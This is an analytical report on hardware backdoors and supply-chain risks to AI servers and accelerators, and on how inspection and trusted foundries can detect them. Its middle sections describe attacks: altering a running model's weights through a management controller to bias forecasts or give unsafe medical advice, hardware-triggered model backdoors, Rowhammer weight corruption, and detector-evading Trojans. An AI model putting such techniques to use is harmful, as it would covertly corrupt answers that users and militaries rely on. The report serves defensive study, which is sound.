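The counterfeit Cisco routers from around 2008 are also better classed as fakes, although Sahu lists them as a rare confirmed case of routers "with backdoors". The FBI found about 3,500 counterfeit Cisco components in the United States, some of them in military and government networks, but Cisco said at the time that it had found no sign of the re-engineering the FBI was worried about.

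### Allegations that outsiders cannot check

Bloomberg Businessweek reported in October 2018 that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server boards at factories working for Supermicro, an American server company. The chips supposedly gave access to the servers through the management controller. Bloomberg cited 17 people and said the attack had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued detailed denials, which the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt. Supermicro later announced that an outside firm had tested its boards and found no malicious hardware.

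Bloomberg published a broader follow-up in February 2021, with more sources. It reported that in 2010 the Pentagon had found thousands of its Supermicro servers sending data about military networks to China, because of code hidden in the chips that start the machines. It also reported that in 2014 Intel had traced a break-in to malware from Supermicro's update site. Supermicro called the allegations inaccurate, and the NSA said it could not confirm the Pentagon incident.

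The 2018 report deserves more doubt than the 2021 one. It depends on an altered board, and in eight years nobody has shown one in public, although the attack supposedly reached dozens of large companies with skilled engineers. New Electronics' *Trust no-one* raises the possibility that an extra component was there but did not do what Bloomberg's sources believed. The 2021 claims describe more ordinary attacks, through firmware and updates, which many attackers could carry out. But these claims still rest on people's accounts of unpublished investigations.

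In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts who took apart Chinese-made power inverters had found communication devices missing from the product documents. Inverters convert electricity from solar panels and batteries into the form the grid uses. Some of the devices were cellular radios, which could bypass the firewalls that owners use to keep the makers out. Reuters's two sources did not name the makers or say how many units they had examined. The US Department of Energy said such functions might not be malicious but that buyers needed to know about them. China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called a smear. That August, an American highway agency warned operators of solar-powered road equipment to look for hidden radios.

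An undocumented radio could be there for maintenance, or because the maker used one board for several products. An outside laboratory would need the model numbers, the firmware and a record of the radio's transmissions to tell these explanations apart from sabotage. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, most reports of hardware backdoors have ended in allegations and counter-allegations, and China's 2025 accusation against Nvidia has had a similar reception.

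### Why the record is so thin

Sahu surveyed the subject for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, and found only two publicly reported examples, the ProASIC3 and Supermicro. Neither is a confirmed attack on a foundry. An older story comes closest to a Trojan in a weapon. In 2008 IEEE Spectrum magazine reported speculation that a hidden switch in commercial processors had shut down Syrian radar before an Israeli air strike in 2007, but nobody has produced the processors.

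One explanation is that such attacks are rare because, as Sahu argues, they are too difficult and risky to be worthwhile. The confirmed operations support this argument. The CIA and the NSA had money, expert chip designers and influence over American companies, yet the operations that became public relied on buying a company, opening boxes and asking a manufacturer for help. An agency that can use these methods has little reason to alter transistors.

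The same cases also support the opposite explanation, that such attacks seldom come to light. Crypto AG's owners kept their secret for decades from governments that had strong reason to look, and the public learned of it from internal histories. The NSA's interceptions became public through a leak, and the sabotage of the pagers became known when they exploded. No customer's inspection exposed any of the three operations to the public.

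Companies disclose little even when the stakes are low. Defence companies had apparently not reported most of the Senate committee's 1,800 cases to the Pentagon or the police, according to IndustryWeek's *Senate Report Reveals Extent of Chinese Counterfeit Parts in Defense Industry*. Boeing did not report a suspect part in the Navy's P-8A surveillance plane until the committee started asking. A chip maker that found a Trojan would have a stronger motive to keep quiet because, as Sahu notes, it might be unable to repair the chips it had already sold. An attacker could also disguise a backdoor as a design mistake, so that even if it were discovered publicly, it would be recorded as an ordinary vulnerability.

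A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose there are N Trojans in service and each has an independent chance p of becoming public. The probability that the public knows of none is

(1 − p)ᴺ

If half of all Trojans eventually came to light, five of them would all stay secret only about 3% of the time, so an empty record would be good evidence that very few exist. If only one in a hundred came to light, a hundred Trojans would all stay secret about 37% of the time, so an empty record would be almost no evidence of how many exist. Nobody knows the real fraction, but it surely differs between kinds of attack. Researchers and commercial laboratories often take apart popular chips, so over the years they would have many chances to find a Trojan built into every copy of a mass-market GPU, but they might never get to examine a few altered copies sent to one air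 force.

The lack of documented Trojans is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread Trojans in popular chips, but weak evidence against a targeted one. The public record is also lopsided, because most of what it shows about governments' methods comes from American leaks and an operation that Israel acknowledged. No comparable leak has shown how China's agencies weigh these risks. China has authority over many of the world's electronics factories and may find the trade-off more attractive than the CIA did.

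This record can help a military buyer decide where to look, but it cannot give the probability that a given chip is clean. The confirmed operations relied on ownership of the maker, its cooperation or access to the delivery route. The best-documented hidden access of 2026 was in firmware that anyone could download from the maker's website.

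## What is different about AI accelerators and AI servers

An attacker can change an AI model's output without putting a Trojan in the GPU, because some of the many smaller devices in the server can access the model while it runs.

A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns a question or a photograph into an answer. When the model starts, the server copies the weights from storage into the GPUs' memory. The GPUs then combine them with each input through billions of multiplications and additions. Someone who can change the weights, the input or the results of these calculations can change the answer.

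### The other devices in the server

| Component | Its ordinary job | What a compromised one could do |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor and operating system | Start the model and send it work | Read or change the model, the questions and the answers |
| GPU driver (the software that operates the GPU) | Pass programs and data to the GPU | Read or change whatever it passes on |
| Memory | Hold the weights and unfinished calculations | Return altered numbers |
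| Storage drives | Keep the model's files | Supply an altered copy of the model |
| Network cards | Move data between servers | Copy or change that data, and sometimes the server's memory |
| Switches between GPUs | Carry partial results from one GPU to another | Copy, change or delay those results |
| Management controller | Let administrators run the server remotely | Change start-up settings, install firmware, take over the main processor |
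| Power and cooling controllers | Supply electricity and remove heat | Shut the server down, or cause errors with a wrong voltage |

Several of these devices need deep access to the server to work. A network card usually writes incoming data straight into the server's memory, because sending everything through the main processor would be too slow. A circuit called an IOMMU can confine each device to its own part of the memory, but only if it is switched on. Some AI servers also have a data processing unit, which is a network card with its own processors and operating system. Owners often use it for security tasks such as filtering traffic, so an intruder who controlled it could bypass those defences.

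Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the security company Eclypsium considers the main computer the easiest target. This computer runs an operating system and GPU drivers, which many attackers already know how to break into. The smaller devices suit a more patient attacker, because few owners monitor them closely.

### Nvidia's audit of a management controller

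NVIDIA's in-house hacking team examined American Megatrends (AMI) management-controller firmware, which many server makers use, according to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. Without access to the source code, the team found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits, programs that use a vulnerability to break in.

One exploit took over the controller before anyone had logged in. From the controller, the team got into the server's operating system without a password. The team also showed that the controller could turn off Secure Boot, a check that lets only approved software start. The attacks were easier because the firmware lacked several protections that have been standard in ordinary software for years. Some of the other attacks required a password for the controller, but the team found ways to get one.

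Nvidia presents these as programming mistakes, and AMI patched them. However, the team also found an undocumented command that could read and write the controller's memory. An intruder could use this command, like the ProASIC3's hidden test interface, whatever its original purpose.

Other controllers have similar problems. In August 2026, the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from makers including HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and Supermicro, as reported in TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. Its scans also found about 86,000 controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. A classified data centre should have no controllers exposed in this way, since Nvidia and others advise owners to keep them on a separate network. But a separate network would not protect against a supplier who delivered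 controllers with altered firmware. Open source firmware is not guaranteed to be safe either. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a post on runZero's website, disclosed a way to bypass the login check in OpenBMC, an open source controller firmware.

### Changing a model's answers from outside the GPU

On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium published a demonstration of what an intruder could do with this kind of access. Nvidia took part as a partner, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). The researchers remotely changed a running model's weights and made it assign a higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) adds in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that such an attack takes less than a minute and that, according to Eclypsium,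 the model's users notice nothing.

*AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) explains that, for the attack to work, the intruder had to control either the data processing unit or the management controller, and certain protections had to be off. An intruder with that much control could also steal the model or shut the server down. The new result is that the intruder could make the model give a particular false answer and otherwise leave it running. Eclypsium's report warns that a model used for programming could start writing code with a weakness chosen by the attacker. An army could then install that code on computers the attacker had never reached.

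Nvidia replied that the industry already knew about such hypothetical scenarios and that strong protection of memory access blocks this route. Eclypsium answered that the protection depends on how the owner configures and uses it. Owners sometimes leave protections off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes two attacks that used errors in a GPU's memory to take over the whole computer. Both required the IOMMU to be off, which was the default in the computer's start-up settings. A compromised management controller may be able to change such settings, since changing start-up settings is one of its functions.

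Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a service that checks AI servers, GPUs and management controllers for tampering. In December 2025 it announced that it had joined Nvidia's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because it had just announced a security platform for AI. Two independent hardware experts reviewed the findings for CNN and judged them credible, which supports the claim that the attack works under the stated conditions. The demonstration does not include an estimate of how many real servers meet those conditions.

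### Why users might not notice

Military users often ask AI for judgements that they can't check against a known answer. A forecast of a 30% chance that China will invade Taiwan, for instance, may have been reasonable even if China never invades. In spring 2026, according to Kalaycı, a mistaken AI-assisted American intelligence report could have led the US Navy to stop a Chinese ship that was supposedly carrying nuclear parts. The mistake was apparently an ordinary error, but a deliberate one could have looked the same to the officers who received the report.

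Tests with known answers can miss a backdoor that causes only a few mistakes. A model that recognises vehicles correctly 95% of the time will make about 50 mistakes in a test of 1,000 images. By chance, the total will fall between about 37 and 63 in 19 out of 20 such tests. If a backdoor added five mistakes, the total would probably still fall within that range, even if all five involved the same type of missile launcher.

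Small differences between two machines' results are normal, so checking whether their numbers are identical isn't a simple test for tampering. Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order of the steps can affect the answer. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, the result rounds back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. GPUs divide long sums among thousands of small processors, and different models of GPU may divide them differently. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely words a language model picks, and the rest of its answer may then change too.

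An attacker can also use these differences to trigger a backdoor in a model. In 2026 the security company CertiK demonstrated a backdoor that activates only on particular hardware and makes the model misuse the programs it can operate, according to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026). A buyer who tested the model on a different type of GPU might find nothing wrong. The malicious part is in the model, so the hardware can be genuine.

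### Accidental errors in large clusters

Companies that run large numbers of computers already have trouble noticing accidental errors in their results. Sometimes a chip makes an error that neither the chip nor the software reports, which engineers call silent data corruption. The usual causes are manufacturing defects that factory tests missed and wear as the chip ages.

Google engineers reported in 2021 that they found a few such faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. In 2025 Meta put the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with about one per million for errors caused by cosmic rays. At Meta's rate, a rack with 72 GPUs would have about a 7% chance of containing at least one faulty GPU, and a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would contain about 16 faulty ones.

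Meta used a cluster of up to 16,384 GPUs to train its Llama 3 model. During 54 days of training, the company recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed six of them to silent data corruption. Google wrote in its 2023 report on the first Gemini models that it expected such errors to affect training every week or two. These figures include only detected errors, so the true rates are probably higher.

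Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, ran the same training work on healthy machines and on machines that had failed their operator's tests. The individual errors were mostly small, but the models trained on the faulty machines ended up with different weights, and in some cases the usual measure of training progress showed no clear sign of trouble.

These accidents suggest that altered results could go unnoticed for some time, though they don't show how common sabotage is. A deliberate change could be even harder to find. A defective chip tends to repeat its errors and may eventually fail a diagnostic test, whereas an attacker can design a payload to stay inactive during the tests that operators normally run. Companies with thousands of identical machines can at least compare them with one another, but an armed force with a single rack has far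 fewer machines to compare.

### How much damage one changed number can do

Most single changes to a model make almost no difference, because an answer depends on millions or billions of weights, but a few can each ruin the model's answers. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed this on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. The paper used an effect called Rowhammer, in which a program that reads some rows of a memory chip very rapidly can disturb the electrical charge in neighbouring rows and flip a stored 0 to 1 or the reverse.

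The researchers produced only eight bit flips in the parts of the memory they attacked, but one was enough to disable a model. Each weight was a 16-bit number, and flipping one particular bit typically multiplies a small weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. In five image-recognition models, a single flip reduced accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards*.

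GPUHammer exploits a flaw rather than a backdoor, because the weakness comes from packing memory cells close together. The attacker had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, with the memory's error correction off. A military owner that does not share its GPUs with strangers is therefore less exposed than a cloud customer. A model that suddenly gets almost everything wrong is easy to notice, so this experiment is better evidence for sabotage than for the quiet manipulation that Eclypsium demonstrated.

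Nvidia advised owners to turn on error correction, which stores extra bits so that the GPU can repair a single flipped bit and detect two. On the A6000, this slows AI work by about 10% and reduces usable memory by about 6%. This advice was adequate for about a year. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used a more intense version of the attack on four workstation GPUs and produced up to 23,500 times as many flips as the original. With error correction on, the attack caused an error that an A6000 could not repair about once an hour, and each one stopped the GPU until someone reset it. Occasionally three bits flipped together, which error correction can mistake for a smaller error and repair wrongly without warning. The researchers also used such errors to gain full control of the computer.

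Both studies attacked GDDR6 memory. Large data-centre GPUs, including those in the Navy's machine in Monterey, use a different type, HBM. Researchers have caused Rowhammer errors in an older version of HBM on laboratory equipment, so HBM is not immune in principle, but neither of the two studies shows an attack on a data-centre GPU.

### Testing the model and the hardware separately

Many buyers would check the model and the server separately, because they often come from different suppliers. They can verify the model's digital signature. When NVIDIA signs a model, the signature covers a cryptographic fingerprint of every file, so verifying it would reveal any later change to a file. To check the server, buyers can run diagnostic programs and compare the firmware with the maker's list of approved versions.

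The complete system can pass both the signature check and the diagnostics and still give false answers. The signature applies to the files, but the GPUs use a copy of the weights in memory, and an intruder can change that copy after the check. Eclypsium's report calls this an "integrity gap" (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026). Diagnostic programs use their own test data, so they may never create the conditions that activate a payload.

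An attacker who can alter both the model and the accelerator can exploit their separation. Amgain, Paria and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* that a model that passes inspection on trusted hardware can misbehave on a compromised accelerator. They did not physically test a chip, so their study does not show whether laboratory measurements would expose the alteration.

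Osborne (2026) argues in *AI's hidden attack surface* that nobody can vouch for a model without vouching for the chips it runs on. CertiK's demonstration suggests that vouching for the chips is not enough. A buyer therefore also needs to test the delivered model on the delivered server, with the firmware and settings the server will have in service, and repeat the test after every update. The IOMMU and error correction should be on during the test and stay on afterwards.

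As the vehicle example shows, total scores are a poor guide in such a test. The buyer would do better to give the same questions to a second machine, preferably one with a different supply chain, and compare the answers one by one. Rounding will cause some disagreements, and someone has to examine them, especially if they cluster around one subject. This comparison would have a good chance of exposing a change that affects many answers, such as the bias in the Taiwan forecasts. It would probably miss a payload triggered only by an input the testers never try. To find that, the buyer would have to inspect the chips and firmware directly, or keep checking the accelerator's results while it is in service.

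## What testing and inspection can find

A buyer can look for a backdoor in a chip by running it, measuring its power use and timing, photographing its circuitry or examining its design files. Each method finds some backdoors that the others miss, but even a buyer who uses all of them cannot yet confirm that a whole AI accelerator has none.

| Method | What the buyer needs | What it tends to miss |
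|---|---|---|
| Functional testing | A working chip and a list of correct answers | A function that waits for a rare trigger |
| Power and timing measurement | A known-good chip, or measurements from one | A small Trojan on a large chip |
| Imaging | Chips to destroy, a laboratory and the layout | Changes that look like the original, and altered chips outside the sample |
| Design review and formal proof | The design files | Anything added later, and harms that nobody thought to rule out |

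### Running the chip

In a functional test, engineers feed inputs to the chip and compare its outputs with the correct ones, taken from the specification or a simulation of the design. Chip makers already run these tests to find manufacturing defects. The tests would probably expose a Trojan that corrupted results all the time, but not one that activated only on a rare trigger.

Trying every value of a 64-bit trigger would take centuries, but the engineers might hit the right one by luck. If they try N numbers at random, and N is much smaller than 2⁶⁴, their chance is about

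P ≈ N / 2⁶⁴

A machine running a billion tests a second for a year would complete about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ tests and have about a 0.17% chance of hitting a 64-bit trigger. A hundred such machines would raise the chance to about 16%. The attacker could cancel that gain by making the trigger seven bits longer, because each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities and needs only a few more gates. Short triggers are much easier to find, since one machine at the same speed could try every 32-bit number in about four seconds.

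Engineers can improve their chances of finding a backdoor by choosing inputs that exercise the rarely used parts of a circuit, where an attacker is likely to attach a trigger. They normally need the design to find those parts. *COVERT* (2026) tries to help buyers of off-the-shelf chips by using statistical methods to activate events inside the hardware. But some triggers, such as the build-up of charge in the A2 circuit, are not data values.

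### Measuring power and timing

A transistor draws a little current when it switches, and each gate on a signal's path delays the signal slightly. A Trojan can therefore affect a chip's power use or timing even while the chip gives correct answers. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) describes a dormant Trojan's effect on power use as subtle and an active Trojan's effect as pronounced.

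To look for the effects of a hidden backdoor, engineers run the same inputs on the suspect chip and a reference chip. They record each chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions many times and average the recordings to reduce noise. Then they check whether the two chips differ by more than two untampered chips would.

Even chips without Trojans differ from one another because no factory makes every transistor exactly alike. According to *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans*, this variation can hide a Trojan. The problem gets worse as chips grow. NVIDIA says its Rubin GPU, the generation after the one in the Monterey machine, has 336 billion transistors, so a Trojan of 10,000 transistors would make up about one part in 34 million of the chip. Engineers can measure one small region at a time so that the Trojan makes up more of what they record, but they then have to repeat the work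 across the whole chip.

### Why the buyer needs a known-good reference

Engineers call a chip they know to be clean a "golden" chip. Golden chips are hard to obtain, since a buyer with a reliable source of clean chips would have little need to test others. One way around this is to measure a batch of chips, then take a few apart and examine their circuitry. If those few are clean, their measurements can serve as the reference for the rest.

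*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) reports that most methods using electromagnetic emissions still depend on a golden chip or labelled examples. Its method instead sorts a chip's emissions into groups and looks for one that does not belong. The method is meant for active Trojans, so the tester has to set off the trigger first.

A buyer without any reference can compare chips of the same type with one another. This could expose a few altered copies in a large delivery, but if every copy contains the same Trojan, they will all match.

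### Photographing the circuitry

Imaging does not depend on the trigger, because the extra or altered circuitry is there even when inactive. A chip has transistors at the bottom and many layers of wiring above them. An electron microscope can image only the surface, so a laboratory has to photograph and remove each layer in turn to capture the whole circuit. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* calls this a very delicate process, and it destroys the chip.

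In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues ran an unusually complete public test of imaging, described in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They used four real chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre (nm) manufacturing generations, where a smaller number means smaller, denser circuitry. A "red team" made ten changes to the design files for each chip. It altered the files instead of the chips because a finished chip is hard to rebuild, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains. A "blue team" then had to find where each chip differed from its files, without knowing where the changes were or what to look for.

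The changes involved standard cells, which are small ready-made groups of transistors that each carry out a simple operation. Four changes on each chip imitated added circuitry, with a working cell on the chip where the altered file showed only filler. The other six imitated replacements, with one type of working cell in place of another. In all, the red team changed 40 of about 3.4 million cells.

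The blue team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until it reached the bottom layer, which holds the cells. It then photographed this layer with an electron microscope. The picture of the 65 nm chip alone consists of 4,225 images. Software joined the images, lined them up with the design file, cut out every cell and compared it with another cell with the same label.

| Chip | Cells checked | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
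|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, so an analyst would have had to check 554 suspicious cells, which is a manageable number. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. The university suggests that a clean room and a microscope built for chips would give better results.

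This success depended on generous assumptions. Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original design was clean and that the buyer had the design files, so only the factory and the delivery route were suspect. The red team chose its positions at random, whereas an attacker would choose the changes that are hardest to see. The blue team examined only the layer of cells, so its method would miss a change confined to the wiring above and could miss the dopant changes that Becker and colleagues demonstrated.

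### Cells that look the same

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reexamined the same images to find out why the 28 nm chip was harder. Their software compared only the positions of the vias, the small vertical connections that show up as bright spots, and combined up to 50 examples of each type of cell to remove noise. It found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first team had missed. It raised 91 false alarms on the 28 nm chip but more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, where it mistook other bright marks for vias.

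They also found a problem that better software cannot solve. In three of the four sets of cells, some cells with different functions had identical via patterns. There was one such pair at 90 nm, one at 40 nm and five at 28 nm. Most of the pairs had opposite functions, so swapping one cell for the other would reverse a signal without changing the picture. In a design study, Dorschel and colleagues showed that a few such swaps could create a working backdoor, although they did not manufacture the chip.

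Designers can avoid the lookalike cells from the start, so that any swap an attacker makes is visible. For one processor design at 28 nm, excluding nine types of cell increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A buyer cannot apply this remedy to a finished chip. Dorschel and colleagues predict that generations smaller than 28 nm will contain more lookalikes, but they had only one chip at 28 nm and none below it.

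### How many chips to destroy

A laboratory that destroys the chips it inspects can examine only a sample. Suppose a fraction f of a large production run contains a Trojan, and the laboratory picks n chips at random. The probability that it picks no altered chip at all is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are altered, the buyer needs a sample of 299 to have 95% confidence of catching at least one. If 0.1% are altered, the buyer needs 2,995. A sample of 299 GPUs would fill more than four racks like the Navy's, each rack worth an estimated $15 million, and none of the GPUs would work after testing.

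The formula also assumes that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. If it recognised only half of them, the sample for the 1% case would have to double to 598. If the Trojan consisted of lookalike cells, the laboratory would miss it in every chip, and a larger sample would not help.

Sampling works much better against an attacker who alters a mask than against one who intercepts a delivery. An altered mask affects every chip in the run, so examining one can be enough to expose it, whereas someone who intercepts a delivery may alter only one chip. If one of the 72 GPUs in a rack were altered and the buyer took ten apart, it would have about a 14% chance of picking the altered one. The other 62 would go into service without the buyer knowing whether they had been altered.

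### How far imaging is from an AI accelerator

The inspected areas of the Bochum chips were about one to two square millimetres. A Rubin GPU contains two pieces of silicon, each around 800 square millimetres, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. At the speed of the 28 nm test, one microscope would take nearly seven years to photograph the bottom layer of one GPU.

The images would also have to be much sharper. *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that TSMC makes Rubin on its 3 nm process. "3 nm" is a product name rather than a measurement of any part of the chip, but the details are certainly far smaller than at 28 nm. If the job needed pixels a quarter as wide, there would be 16 times as many of them, and the same microscope would take more than a century. A laboratory could shorten this by using faster microscopes and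 running many of them side by side.

Larger chips also produce more false alarms. Even the improved software wrongly flagged about one cell in 16,000 at 28 nm. If Rubin had one cell for every ten transistors, which is a rough guess, the same rate would produce about two million false alarms. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need about 17 years of full-time work.

X-rays can image the layers without removing them, and their resolution has become very good. The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland has imaged part of a modern commercial chip in three dimensions with details as small as 4 nm. It first cut out a piece of the chip less than 5 micrometres across, then imaged it with X-rays from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. A Rubin GPU would yield about 80 million such pieces. An earlier method from the institute avoids cutting out a piece, but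 its resolution was 18.9 nm. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, acknowledge that such methods are too slow for large-scale inspection, but hope to speed them up by using the regular structure of chips to take fewer measurements.

Most buyers have no synchrotron, but X-ray imaging of chips is also possible in an ordinary laboratory. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, produced X-rays with a converted electron microscope. They imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over ten hours, and think two would have been enough. Their previous detector had taken about 240 hours for the same region. However, the resolution was only 75 to 80 nm, and even at two hours per region,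 scanning the circuitry of a Rubin GPU would take about a thousand years if its layers were as thick as the sample's. Synchrotron research also still often involves small areas of older chips. *BeST* (November 2026) reported a new way of reconstructing X-ray images and tested it on part of a 40 nm microcontroller.

### Reading and proving the design

Imaging can show that a chip matches its layout, but engineers still have to check the design itself for backdoors. In a design review, they read the source code and ask what each part is for. The review depends on human attention, and a large design has far more code than one person can follow.

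Formal verification uses mathematics to replace some of the manual reading of a circuit's design. Engineers write down a property that should always hold, such as "no ordinary program can change the processor's privilege level". Software then translates the property and the circuit into logical formulas and searches for a sequence of inputs that would violate the property. If it finds one, it shows the engineers that sequence. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every possible input.

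Formal methods can find a trigger that random testing would almost never hit. The verification software can start from the forbidden result and work backwards through the gates to the number that causes it, so it does not have to guess a 64-bit number. Formal methods can also check that the gates the design software produces match the source code.

A formal proof covers only the properties that engineers specify. A processor proven to obey its rules about privilege levels could still leak an encryption key. Proofs also become much harder as the circuit and its memory grow, so engineers usually prove properties of individual parts and make assumptions about how the parts fit together. Because a proof applies to the design files, it cannot rule out a change made at the foundry.

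### Language models as reviewers

Language models can read design code much faster than people, and recent results look impressive at first. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a model trained on chip code to turn each design into a list of numbers, then trained a second program to recognise Trojans from those numbers. The method scored 0.99 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of Trojans found with the share of alarms that are correct. It also pointed to the suspicious lines, with a score of up to 0.93.

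The test was much easier than screening real designs. The designs averaged only about 110 lines, and another language model, GPT-4.1, had written the Trojans. About 80% of the designs contained one, so a program that labeled every design malicious would have scored about 0.89. Almost all the blocks in a real design library would be clean. If one block in 10,000 contained a Trojan, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 100 clean blocks for every malicious one.

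An attacker can also use a detector to refine a Trojan. The survey *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) describes TrojanGYM, a system that keeps rearranging a Trojan's circuitry until detection software stops recognising it. Its Trojans evaded one family of detectors 83% of the time. The survey also reports that current language models are poor at analysing how several chips in one package work together, and large GPUs come in such packages.

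Results on realistic designs are more modest. *SecRTL-Bench* (2026) tested language models on real design blocks and found clear limits in their security analysis. The models were much better at diagnosing vulnerabilities than at repairing them. Their weakness at repair matters less to a buyer, who mainly wants to know whether to reject a block. The benchmark also covers vulnerabilities in general, and a deliberately disguised Trojan may be harder to find.

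The more promising approach is to have a language model suggest possible bugs and check them with conventional tools. In *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026), a model searches the security-related parts of a chip for known types of weakness. For each suspected bug, it writes a property that the circuit should satisfy, and conventional design tools test that property. A wrong suggestion wastes some time but cannot make the tools prove a property that the circuit lacks. The model can still overlook a Trojan or write a property that is too weak to expose it. This work used GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, so repeating it today would probably find more.

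Other researchers are trying to find Trojans after design software has turned the code into gates. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) attempts this without a golden chip. This could help a customer that has no source code, but the customer would still need the gate files.

### Can inspection replace trust in the factory?

Experts disagree widely about how well testing and inspection can find hidden backdoors. The Bochum team was cautiously optimistic based on its results. Saarinen (2025), in *Chip related security and availability*, calls finding deliberate backdoors in modern chips "near-impossible" and puts the limit of reverse engineering at about 40 nm, "with luck".

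Saarinen and the Bochum team disagree less than it seems, because they have different tasks in mind. Saarinen was thinking of reverse engineering, which means working out an unknown circuit from the chip alone, and of processors with billions of transistors. The Bochum team already had the layout and only had to check whether the chip matched it, which is why it could get useful results at 28 nm.

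Inspection can greatly reduce how much a buyer has to trust the foundry that makes a custom chip of 28 nm or larger, provided the buyer owns the layout, avoids lookalike cells and can spare some chips for inspection. Many military chips could meet these conditions, since a radio or a missile does not always need the newest process. The buyer would still have to trust its own designers, their software and the laboratory, and make sure that nobody swapped the chips on the way there.

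A buyer of ready-made GPUs is in a much weaker position. It does not have the layout, and nobody has publicly shown a way to check as many transistors as a GPU contains. Nvidia could share enough of the layout to help without giving away its design. The files that Puschner and colleagues released to other researchers show only each cell's outline and an anonymous label, which was enough for Dorschel's team to find every replaced cell. An independent laboratory could use similar files to check a few square millimetres of a GPU, such as the circuits that store keys or control access to memory. This could reveal changes TSMC made during manufacturing, but not a backdoor in Nvidia's own design.

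## Making chips in-house or buying from accredited factories

A buyer that cannot inspect every chip can try to control the factory instead. The United States makes many of the chips for its nuclear weapons in a government plant and buys other custom military chips from factories it has vetted. Neither kind of factory can make the large AI accelerators that data centres use today.

### The plant that serves the nuclear stockpile

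Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory in New Mexico, develops most of the parts of American nuclear weapons. *Pioneering trusted microelectronics for national security* (Sandia Lab News, 2025) describes its chip plant, the MESA complex, as the country's only source of trusted chips hardened against the radiation of a nuclear war. It says commercial factories can't do this work because the security requirements are too strict and the quantities too small. In 2014, MESA began its largest production run up to then, making wafers for a bomb, a warhead upgrade and a new fuze (Holmes, 2015, *MESA complex starts largest production series in its history*).

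Sandia deliberately uses a feature size of 350 nm in its main manufacturing process, a size commercial chip makers were using in the mid-1990s. Sandia National Laboratories' *Complementary Metal-Oxide Semiconductor (CMOS) 7 Radiation-Hardened Technology* (2023) explains that larger transistors match one another more closely, leak less current and tolerate higher voltages. With proper design and manufacture, they can also better withstand radiation, shock and changes in temperature. These qualities matter more than speed in a weapon that may spend decades in storage and then has to work once.

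Large features also make a chip easier to inspect. The Bochum team found every change it was looking for at 90 nm, and Sandia's circuits have much larger features. Some of Sandia's chips start as a standard grid of circuitry, which engineers customise by changing only the connections between wiring layers. Sandia says the regular pattern makes these chips easier to verify. The larger of its two standard grids has 276,000 logic gates. If each gate has about four transistors, Nvidia's Rubin GPU has roughly 300,000 times as many transistors as the grid.

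### What a government plant still buys from outsiders

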